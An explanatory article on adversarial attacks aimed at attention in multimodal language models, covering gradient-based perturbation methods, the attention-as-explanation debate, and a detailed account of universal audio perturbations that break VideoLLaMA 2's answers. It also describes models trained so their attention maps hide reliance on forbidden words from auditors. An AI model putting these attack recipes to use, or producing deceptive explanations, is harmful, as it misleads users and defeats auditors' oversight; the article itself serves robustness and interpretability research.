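# Adversarial manipulation of attention in multimodal models and its effect on accuracy

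## Attention in models that see and hear, and what it means to attack it

A multimodal language model takes in images, video or sound together with text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a film clip. Almost all such models use attention, an operation that assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to set how much each small piece of the input contributes to the computation at every other piece. Anyone with access to the model's internals can overlay these numbers on a picture as a heatmap, and people often assume the bright areas show the evidence behind the answer. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, usually a small one, that makes the model malfunction. Many attackers aim directly for a wrong answer, but some target the attention instead, which sometimes lowers accuracy a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

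Research on these attacks focuses mostly on visual input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works with full experimental details. Of these, 58 involve image or video input, nine involve audio, and four specifically target video. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so it excludes recent preprints.

### From a clip to an answer

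*VideoLLaMA 2* (Cheng, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes a model designed to answer questions such as "Which instrument starts first?" about a clip of a street band. The model's design is typical enough to follow in detail.

The model samples a fixed number of frames from the clip, eight in the design experiments, and resizes each to 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, the part that turns an image or a recording into vectors, is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP processes each frame separately, dividing it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and producing one vector per patch, or 4,608 vectors for eight frames. A connector built from convolutions then halves the grid in time, height and width. This leaves 576 vectors, each corresponding to a block of roughly 28 by 28 pixels across two frames. A small network projects them into the language model's space, so that they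 have the same length as its word vectors.

The model converts the sound to a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands. An audio encoder called BEATs turns the spectrogram into vectors, and two linear layers project those into the same space. A tokenizer splits the question into pieces of words, each of which has a learned vector. The model then joins all the vectors into a single sequence. Each unit of that sequence is called a token, whether it began as a piece of a word, a block of video or a short stretch of sound.

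Cheng and colleagues kept the visual and audio branches independent, so visual and audio information is first combined inside the language model. Each layer of the language model updates the vector of every token. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

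### How attention works

Tokens exchange information through attention. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. From each hidden state the model computes three further vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and with d_k as the length of a key, the formula is

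$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

To compute attention for one token, the model takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of each token in the sequence and divides each dot product by the square root of d_k. The results, called attention logits, can be any size. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, which gives attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

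Suppose the token that produces the answer has attention logits of 2 for a video token, 1 for a sound token and 0 for a word. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker raises the sound logit from 1 to 3, the sound token's weight rises to 0.71 and the video token's weight falls to 0.26, even though the video logit hasn't changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, changing one logit changes every weight, so it matters whether an experiment measured logits or weights.

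Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by the square root of d_k because they suspected that the dot products of long vectors would otherwise grow large and push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny. Tiny gradients hamper training, and they also hamper an attacker who works with gradients wherever a model's attention is already close to all-or-nothing.

A layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 64, and hidden states of length 512. A residual connection then adds the heads' combined output to the existing hidden state. The layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed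 that the heads in a layer act independently and that their outputs add up. Apart from some rescaling, the hidden state at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

In their analysis, the attention weights determine which tokens a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and how that enters the hidden state. A heatmap shows only the weights. A large weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing, which is one of several ways the weights can change without changing the output.

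*Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a newer model that also joins all its inputs into one sequence, in order of time, with a sound token for about every 160 milliseconds. But only some of its layers use attention. The others carry earlier context forward in a summary of fixed size. The attention layers first select blocks of the sequence, then compute weights only within those blocks. Information about a sound can therefore reach the answer without showing up in any attention map.

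### An attack as an optimisation problem

How much an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions: a white-box attacker knows the model completely, a black-box attacker can only send it queries, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. The white-box case matters most for attention because it lets the attacker compute gradients, which measure how any number inside the model would respond to a slight change in each pixel or audio sample.

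The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, subject to a size limit, usually that no element of δ may exceed a budget ε in magnitude. For images, a budget of 4/255 means that each colour value may change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker then chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from its goal, and searches for the permitted δ that minimises it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must make it produce a particular output.

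The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark for attacks and defences. Written for a loss L that the attacker wants to lower, one step is

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L(x+\delta_k))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each element of the input would raise the loss. The attacker moves each element a fixed distance α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then clips any element that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and the cycle repeats. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 4/255, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps. The attacker uses the remaining steps, often about a hundred in total, to find a better combination of directions across the whole image.

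This procedure does not guarantee the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times per image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which is good evidence that gradient methods will not do much better. But they tested small image classifiers with a loss on the classification, so their finding may not hold for a loss on attention inside a model with billions of parameters. When an attack on attention does not change accuracy, weak optimisation is always a possible reason.

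### Four places to aim

The search is much the same in every case, but the attacker can measure the loss at any of four main points in the computation.

The earliest point of attack is the encoder's output. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) minimise the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean image and those of the altered one, so that the two point in directions as different as the budget allows. This requires the encoder's parameters but no question, correct answer or access to the language model. The choice of vectors matters because CLIP produces a summary vector, the class token, along with its patch vectors, and the language model typically receives only the patch vectors. Assuming equally large disturbances, Mei and colleagues derive that attacking the class token has at most about 3/16 of the effect of attacking the patch vectors directly, for the encoder they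 used. They also prove that, for a linear projection that loses no direction entirely, a change in the patch vectors must also change the language model's input. The proof does not establish whether the answer changes.

Attention is the second possible target. An attacker who wants the model to neglect the video can minimise the attention mass on the video tokens, which is the total weight they receive across layers, heads and positions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a ratio instead in *Attention Hijacking*. For each head, they divide the average weight that a response token gives to an image token by the average it gives to a text token, and they penalise the perturbation until the ratio reaches a chosen threshold. Comparing averages can give a very different result from comparing sums. With 576 image tokens and a question of 20 tokens, equal averages mean that the image as a whole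 receives almost 29 times as much attention as the question.

An attacker can also compare hidden states further along, in the language model. *LAMP* (2026) includes a loss that pushes the hidden states of the altered input away from those of the clean input across the model's layers. As with the encoder loss, the gradient vanishes at zero perturbation, because the clean and altered vectors coincide and their similarity is at its maximum. The search therefore has to start from nonzero noise.

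The last target is the answer itself. In the untargeted version the attacker lowers the probability of the correct answer. In the targeted version, which Wang and colleagues combine with their attention loss, the attacker minimises

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x+\delta,\,q,\,y_{<t})$$

where q is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired response. Each term assumes that the earlier tokens of that response are already in place, which spares the attacker from having to compute gradients through the whole process of generation.

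Attacks often combine losses. *LAMP*, for example, adds terms for attention weights and for the answer to its loss on hidden states. When a combined attack succeeds, it is hard to tell which term was responsible. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison because it tests all four targets separately on one audio-video model.

In all four cases the attacker changes only the input, not the model's parameters, and does not set attention weights directly. An "attack on attention" is therefore an attack whose loss is computed on attention, and it cannot change attention alone. Changing the pixels or sound samples changes the encoder outputs, which changes the queries and keys but also the values and hidden states. If the answer changes, the cause may be the shift in attention or the altered content of the tokens. An attack on the encoder or the answer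 will also generally shift attention.

### Attention maps and other heatmaps

An attention map shows attention weights laid out over the image or recording. Whoever makes the map chooses which token's attention to show, and which layer and head to take it from or how to average over them. The encoder and connector mix information from elsewhere in the frame into a video token before it enters the language model, so a high weight on the token for the top left corner does not necessarily mean the model used what is in that corner.

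Other heatmaps look similar but are calculated differently. Grad-CAM, first developed for convolutional image classifiers, starts from one chosen output, such as the score for "violin". It takes the feature maps of one layer, weights each by how strongly the score responds to it, adds them up and keeps only the positive values. A different output gives a different map, whereas the attention weights from a single pass through the model are the same whichever answer one wants to explain. Patch-text similarity compares the encoder's vector for each image patch with the vector for a word or caption and colours the patch by how well they match. It doesn't use gradients or the language model's attention weights.

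An explanation map is any heatmap offered to explain a prediction, however it was computed. It is faithful if it marks the parts of the input that the prediction depends on. A successful attack on one kind of map does not prove that other kinds would also change, and an experiment with Grad-CAM is at best indirect evidence about attention.

### Two ways to count the damage

Attack papers report two main numbers that readers easily confuse. The attack success rate of an untargeted attack is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The accuracy drop is accuracy on clean inputs minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points, over all test items.

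Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on clean input. An attack makes three of those eight answers wrong, but it also makes one of the two wrong answers right, which can easily happen in a multiple-choice test when a perturbation shuffles the model's responses.

| | Clean input | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Originally correct (8 items) | 8 right | 5 right, 3 wrong |
| Originally wrong (2 items) | 2 wrong | 1 right, 1 wrong |
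| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The attack success rate is three out of eight, or 37.5%. Accuracy drops by 20 points, and would have dropped by 30 without the lucky correction. If the attack had broken two correct answers and fixed two wrong ones, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, with a success rate of 25%. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when an attack changes many answers.

If a is the clean accuracy, s the attack success rate and c the share of originally wrong answers that the attack corrects, then

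$$\text{accuracy drop}=a\,s-(1-a)\,c$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The formula can also show when published figures are inconsistent. If a model has 95% clean accuracy, an attack can change at most 5% of its answers from wrong to right, so the accuracy drop on the same test items must be within five points of 0.95 times the success rate.

Targeted attacks need to be counted separately because their success rate is the share of trials that produce the attacker's chosen output. A targeted attack can have a success rate of zero and still ruin the model's accuracy by causing other wrong answers.

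## What the mathematics of attention allows

An attack can greatly rearrange a model's attention weights without changing its answer. The weights affect the rest of the computation only through the sum of value vectors that each head outputs. The model then adds that sum to the output of many other heads, passes the result through further layers, and picks the token with the highest score. A change in the weights can disappear at any of these steps.

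### Changes that cancel out

Let aᵢ be the weight that a head gives to the value vector vᵢ when it computes the output for one token. Suppose that each weight changes by an amount δᵢ. The output stays exactly the same, and the weights still sum to 1, if

$$\sum_i \delta_i v_i = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \delta_i = 0$$

If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3 and attention weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the output is 2. Weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 also give 2, even though the middle token changes from the brightest spot on the heatmap to the darkest.

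With N tokens and value vectors of length d, the first condition gives d equations, one for each element of the vectors, and the second adds one more. The weights can therefore change in at least N − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. For 1,000 tokens and d = 128, at least 871 of the 999 independent directions that keep the sum at 1 also leave the output unchanged. In a model that generates text, N counts only the tokens up to the current one.

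Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, derived this count and showed that it still holds when no weight may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can move some distance in any of these directions before one of them reaches zero. In the three-token example, that happens at 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance shrinks when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the other weights are already close to zero, and in the extreme case it can vanish.

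Brunner and colleagues also split the weights into a part that cancels out and a part that reaches the output, and they called the second part effective attention. They compared it with the raw weights in BERT, a text model whose value vectors have length 64. The two were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and beyond that their correlation fell as the texts grew longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked on the token that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. Models that process video often work with sequences far longer than 64 tokens.

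A serious objection to the count is that it treats the weights as free numbers, when a head has to compute them from queries and keys. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that keys of length 64 limit the attention logits of a whole sequence to a matrix of rank 64 at most. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review that gave the same head output as the original. Every one would have required logits of higher rank than the head can produce. Random constructions can't rule out that the head could produce some alternative, but they suggest that it can't produce most of those in the count.

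The constraint is tighter still if only one token's query can change. The attacker then has 64 numbers to adjust and 64 numbers in the output to hold fixed, so in general there is no direction in which the query can change without changing the output. Altering an image also changes the keys of many tokens, which restores some freedom, but it changes their values too.

### Tokens that can trade weight

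If two tokens have the same value vector, a head can shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. If their values are similar, moving a weight w from token i to token j changes the output by w(vⱼ − vᵢ), which is small. Video probably contains many such pairs, since a blank wall, for example, looks much the same from one frame to the next.

Attention weight can also shift between tokens with very small value vectors without changing the output much, because none of them adds much to the sum. The best-known examples are attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention but contribute little to the output. Taking weight from a token with a large value vector does change the output, because that token then contributes less to the sum.

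A token with a small attention weight can contribute more to the output than one with a large weight if its value vector is long enough. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2. That is twice what a value vector of length 1 would contribute with a weight of 1. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) multiplies each weight by its transformed value vector and measures the token's contribution by the length of the result. This measure differs from the raw weights in both short and long texts, whereas effective attention corrects the weights only in long texts.

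The head's output doesn't have to stay exactly the same either. Later layers multiply the hidden state by learned matrices, and a matrix may barely respond to changes in some directions. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) looks for these directions rather than an exact null space, the set of directions with no effect, because an exact null space is brittle in learned matrices.

### Other routes to the answer

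A change in one head's output leaves the outputs of the other heads in the layer and the residual connection unchanged. If three heads each add 1 to the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer, removing one head's output leaves a lead of 2.

Several tokens can also hold the same information. By the middle of the network, earlier layers may have copied the evidence from a video token into neighbouring video tokens or into the words of the question. An attack that reduces attention to the video in the later layers may therefore fail to remove it. A heatmap of those layers would then show little attention to the video, even though the answer still depends on it.

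### The margin

A model's answer is discrete, so it changes only when another token's score overtakes that of the original choice. The original token's score can fall a long way before that happens. The gap between the two scores is called the margin.

In a simplified example, an attention head gives four tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attack reverses their order. Each token has a fixed contribution, which can be positive or negative. The correct answer's lead is the sum of each contribution times its weight, and the model answers correctly as long as that sum is positive.

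| Token contributions | Score with original weights | Score with reversed weights | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, −1 | 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 | holds |
| 2, 2, −1, −1 | 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | flips |

Both rows have the same attention map before the attack and the same reversed map after it. The answer holds in the first row because the three tokens that support it still have 60% of the attention after the reversal. In the second row, the two supporting tokens have only 30%.

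If an attack moves a share m of the attention, the score can change by at most m times the gap between the largest and smallest contributions. The reversal moves 40% of the attention and the gap is 3, so the limit is 1.2. In the first row, the original score of 1.7 is above that limit, so no rearrangement of 40% of the attention could have flipped the answer. In the second row, the reversal lowers the score by the full 1.2.

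### What changes when the attacker alters the input

So far the values have stayed fixed while the weights changed, but an attack on the input changes both. Suppose that in the first row of the table the perturbation reverses the weights and also weakens the three supporting contributions from 2 to 0.5. The score drops to −0.1 and the answer flips. Either change alone would have left the score positive, at 0.35 with only the contributions weakened and 0.8 with only the weights reversed.

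The directions that cancel out also depend on the values, so they shift as the attack proceeds, and a loss computed only on attention has no term to steer the search towards them. The 871 directions therefore show that different attention weights can produce the same output, but not that an attack on the input ever reaches such weights.

An experimenter can identify the mechanism at work by recording the attention weights, the head's output and the final scores as well as the answer. If the weights change but the head's output does not, the changes have cancelled out or attention has moved between similar tokens. If the head's output changes but the final scores do not, the information has travelled by other routes or later layers were insensitive to the change. If the scores change but the answer does not, the leading answer's margin was large enough to keep it ahead. Accuracy alone cannot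 distinguish these cases from one another or from an attack that barely moved attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers ran into these problems in 2019, when they argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their models were simpler than today's. A typical one used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and gives each word a hidden state that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states, and a classifier made a prediction from the average.

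Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first ranked the words in each text by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradient and by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. For the BiLSTM classifiers, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low correlations, since its hidden states mix information from many words and the heatmap assigns each state to a single one.

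They then changed the weights directly, keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. In a scathing film review, the model's attention was concentrated on the word "waste", but an alternative set of weights that put it on "was" gave the same prediction.

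The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model had recognised a diabetic patient, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive. One would expect this from the way contributions add up, since the remaining words could not make up for the loss.

Part of the result may come from the tolerance of 0.01. The predicted probability for the film review was 0.01, so a drop to 0.001 would count as no change even though the underlying score would have moved considerably. The search found weights whose effects cancelled, but it may also have found weights that only made a confident model more confident.

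### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not the conclusions they drew from altered attention weights. A trained model computes these weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace altered the weights independently of those parameters. They also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one output number to preserve, so it was no surprise that they found an alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might offer one valid explanation among several.

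They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On two news datasets, making all attention weights equal lowered F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by less than one point. They dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention could not be expected to explain anything if it contributed nothing.

For the other four, they trained complete adversarial models. Each had to reproduce the original model's predictions while keeping its attention as far as possible from the original's. The table gives the best F1 they obtained at an average distance of at least 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

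| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, adversarial model | Distance from original attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

So a model can compute very different attention weights with its own parameters and perform just as well. This supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. But larger differences hurt performance, at least in the diabetes task, where F1 fell to 0.690 once the distance from the original weights reached 0.646.

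Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that attention weights can identify informative words came from a different test. They imposed fixed weights on a small network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, so the weights could help only by marking useful words. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an adversarial model. The adversarial model had itself scored 0.905, presumably because its hidden states also contained information from elsewhere in the text.

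The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one. They agreed that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

### Removing the most attended parts

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer itself by importance. Its models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again.

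In one group of models, the final attention layer worked on whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Depending on the dataset, between 84% and 90% of test documents kept their predicted class both when Serrano and Smith removed the most attended sentence and when they removed a random one. Redundancy is a likely reason, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. The margin between the predicted class and the others can't fully explain the result, because the predicted probabilities often barely changed either.

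Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. Removing items in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than removing them at random, but ordering them by gradients often took fewer still. Models that read the text with a recurrent network often lost a large share of the items before the class changed. Models whose encoder combined only nearby words needed fewer removals, and models with no encoder needed the fewest. The recurrent network had evidently spread the evidence across many hidden states. Transformers also mix information between tokens, so one should expect similar redundancy in them, though the study did not test any.

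### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to mislead an auditor. They chose words that a model ought not to use, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}a_i\Big)$$

Here I is the set of forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows without limit as the forbidden words' share of the attention approaches 1.

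The method worked on BiLSTMs, on BERT and on a simple model that applied attention directly to word vectors. In one task, only pronouns reliably indicated the correct label. BERT's average attention to them fell from 80.8% to below 0.001%, while its accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.9%. BERT reached 72.8% accuracy without access to the pronouns, so the manipulated model was still using them. In a sentiment task, the method failed on the two simpler models, which lost much of their accuracy, but BERT maintained its accuracy.

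Pruthi and colleagues traced two of the workarounds. The BiLSTM had passed information about the pronouns to the neighbouring words, so it still classified over 99% of the texts correctly when they set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. The simple model could not pass information between words. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, which offset their tiny weights, and its accuracy dropped to about 50% when those weights became zero.

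Manipulated attention also deceived people in a study with only three participants. They looked at heatmaps from models that guessed a person's occupation partly from gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the models used ordinary attention, and none when the attention was manipulated.

This is stronger evidence than results from altering the attention weights of a frozen model, because these models computed the misleading weights themselves. But the developer controlled the training. An attacker who can alter only the input to a trained model cannot add such workarounds and must rely on redundancy the model already has.

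### What later work has settled

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, by Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), argued that both camps had made sound observations and that whether attention is interpretable depends on the task. The equal-weights test and the diabetes exception also suggest this.

Effective attention removes the cancelling directions, but *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) notes that the resulting weights can be negative or greater than 1, so they no longer represent shares. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) proposed a variant called efficient attention, which removes only the cancelling directions whose entries sum to zero, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. They substituted it for the raw weights in recurrent classifiers like those from 2019 and got nearly identical predictions.

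Naim and Asher also gave an incorrect proof that these weights are never negative. If four tokens have weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and their only cancelling direction is (1, 1, −1, −1), removing the component along that direction leaves 0.73, −0.23, 0.25 and 0.25. Both corrections deal only with what happens inside a head. Two sets of weights that still differ after correction can lead to the same answer through redundancy or a wide margin.

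Some researchers see little reason to make attention faithful when other methods already measure how much each input matters, an argument cited in *Order in the Court* (2021). Attention is still used as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, highlights the most attended sentences and checks how the predictions change without them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models produce words that their instructions forbid, treats attention weights as a sign of where information can flow, which leaves open whether the model uses that information.

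## Attacking one audio-video model through seven different targets

Redundancy, cancellation and a wide margin can each protect an answer when attention shifts, but only an experiment can show how well they protect a trained model under attack. Hussain and colleagues attacked VideoLLaMA 2 with seven losses: one on the answer, one on the encoder's output, three on attention, one on the hidden states, and the sum of these six. On the main test, success rates ranged from 10% to 96%. Drawing attention towards the sound made 56% of the originally correct answers wrong, compared with 19% for pushing attention away from the video.

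The study first appeared in January 2026 with three multimodal models, and the detailed figures for VideoLLaMA 2 come from that version. The final version, published in July at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, adds a fourth model and simulated room acoustics. The highest success rate is 96% in both versions.

### One noise for every clip

The attacker changes only the sound, not the picture or the question. The perturbation lasts ten seconds and repeats in longer clips. At 16,000 samples per second, this gives the attacker 160,000 numbers to choose. After adding the perturbation, Hussain and colleagues divide the whole waveform by its largest value so that it fits between −1 and 1, which can also make the original sound quieter.

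Every clip gets the same perturbation, so the noise has to work on clips and questions it was not designed for. An attacker who could compute a new perturbation for each clip would probably succeed more often, so the success rates are not an upper limit on what altered sound can do.

The search uses projected gradient descent, starting from a recording of ringing bells limited to the permitted size. Starting from bells rather than silence also avoids the zero gradient that similarity losses have when there is no perturbation. The search takes one training clip at a time and uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each waveform sample to its recent gradients. It stops after 150 epochs (passes through the training clips), or earlier if the loss has not improved for ten epochs.

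The main training set comes from AVQA, which has about 57,000 multiple-choice questions on clips of everyday scenes. Many of the questions need both sound and picture. The tests use 2,000 questions from AVQA, 2,000 short-answer questions about musical performances from Music-AVQA, and the validation set of AVSD, where the model gives open-ended descriptions of scenes of people at home. Cheng and colleagues had included all three datasets in VideoLLaMA 2's joint training on sound and video, so the attacks had to disrupt the model on tasks it had been trained to do. This training also helps to explain why the model answers 95.6% of the AVQA questions correctly on clean input.

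### The losses

The loss on the answer is the log-probability of the correct answer's tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, given the altered sound x̃, the video v and the question q:

$$L_{\text{answer}}=\sum_j \log p(a_j\mid a_{<j},\tilde{x},v,q)$$

Lowering the log-probability of the correct token works poorly against a confident model. If p is the probability of that token, the gradient of log p with respect to the token's score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9 when p is 0.1. The clips the attacker has already broken therefore contribute the most to the search, while those it still has to break contribute very little.

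The encoder loss compares sound vectors after their projection into the language model's space. With eᵢ as the vector of sound token i in the clean recording, ẽᵢ as its counterpart in the altered one, and Nₐ sound tokens,

$$L_{\text{encoder}}=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i \cos(e_i,\tilde{e}_i)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

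Two of the attention losses use attention mass. For a group of tokens T it is

$$S_T=\sum_l\sum_h\sum_i\sum_{j\in T}A^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

where A is the weight that token i gives to token j in head h of layer l. One attack lowers the attention mass on the video tokens, and the other raises it on the sound tokens.

The sum covers attention from every token, although only a few tokens produce the answer. The attacker may also be unable to change much of the sum. If the video tokens come before the sound tokens, the mask prevents them from attending to the sound, so changing the sound cannot alter their keys, their values or how they attend to other tokens. The attacker can then reduce attention to the video only from later tokens, for example by giving the sound tokens keys that better match those tokens' queries. The two attacks would therefore work in much the same way.

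The remaining attention loss is meant to scramble the pattern. For each head, Hussain and colleagues draw random logits R between the lowest and highest of the actual logits Z, and compare the two after a softmax:

$$L_{\text{random}}=\sum_l\sum_h D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{softmax}(Z^{(l,h)})\,\|\,\text{softmax}(R^{(l,h)})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The attack uses a new random target at each step, so no single attention pattern can match them all. Averaged over many targets, the loss is lowest when each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, so the attack in effect pushes the model toward even attention rather than random attention.

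The hidden-state loss is again an average cosine, this time over all N tokens and all 28 layers of the language model, with h for the clean hidden states and h̃ for the altered ones:

$$L_{\text{hidden}}=\frac{1}{28N}\sum_l\sum_i \cos\big(h^{(l)}_i,\tilde{h}^{(l)}_i\big)$$

Finally, the combined attack adds all six losses with equal weights. The cosine losses lie between −1 and 1, but an attention mass can reach many thousands, because each token's attention weights total 1 in every head of every layer. Unless the code rescales the losses, the attention-mass terms could easily dominate the sum.

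### Success rates on AVQA

The main comparison trained each perturbation on AVQA for up to 150 epochs.

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All six combined | 96.03% |
| Encoder similarity | 89.12% |
| More attention to sound | 56.21% |
| Less attention to video | 18.72% |
| Randomised attention | 17.24% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 15.13% |
| Answer likelihood | 10.27% |

The encoder attack comes within seven points of the combined attack without using the language model. The average cosine between clean and altered sound vectors was still 0.50, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the attack doesn't need to reverse the vectors completely.

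The gap between the two attacks on attention mass is more relevant to what attention controls. Drawing attention to the sound gives more weight to content the noise has already corrupted. Reducing attention to the video only withholds evidence, which the model may still get through other heads or from tokens that copied it earlier. But the 56% doesn't measure the effect of attention alone, because the noise changes the sound tokens' values as well as their attention weights. To separate the two effects, one could run the model on the clean clip with the attention weights recorded under attack.

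The order of the lower rows is unreliable. About 1,912 of the 2,000 test answers were originally correct, so a success rate near 17% has a margin of about 1.7 points either way from sampling error alone. That is enough to reverse the order of the video-attention and randomised-attention attacks. Hussain and colleagues also found that success rates were sensitive to random initialisation. They fixed the random seeds, which lets others repeat a run but doesn't show how much the result would change with another seed.

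### Which layers to attack

Hussain and colleagues also computed three of the losses on only some of the layers. The table gives the success rates on AVQA.

| Loss | Layers 1–10 | Layers 11–18 | Layers 19–28 | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to sound | 39.75% | 11.98% | 2.04% | 56.21% |
| Less attention to video | 2.25% | 27.92% | 2.20% | 18.72% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 32.85% | 2.90% | 2.62% | 15.13% |

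Attacking all layers together increased success substantially only for attention to sound, although they concluded that it does so generally. The video-attention attack did better on layers 11 to 18 alone than on all layers, and the hidden-state attack was more than twice as successful on layers 1 to 10 alone as on all layers.

An attack on all layers could in principle find the same perturbations as an attack on selected layers. But its loss gives a harmless change in one layer as much weight as a change in another that breaks the answer, so the search can use much of the perturbation's allowed size on changes that don't matter. The low success rates of these two attacks in the main comparison therefore partly reflect the choice of layers. With the best layers for each, the hidden-state attack reaches 33% and the video-attention attack 28%, which reverses their order.

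The peak in the middle layers suggests that those layers extract much of the video information VideoLLaMA 2 uses. This isn't conclusive, because the success rates don't measure how far attention moved in each group of layers.

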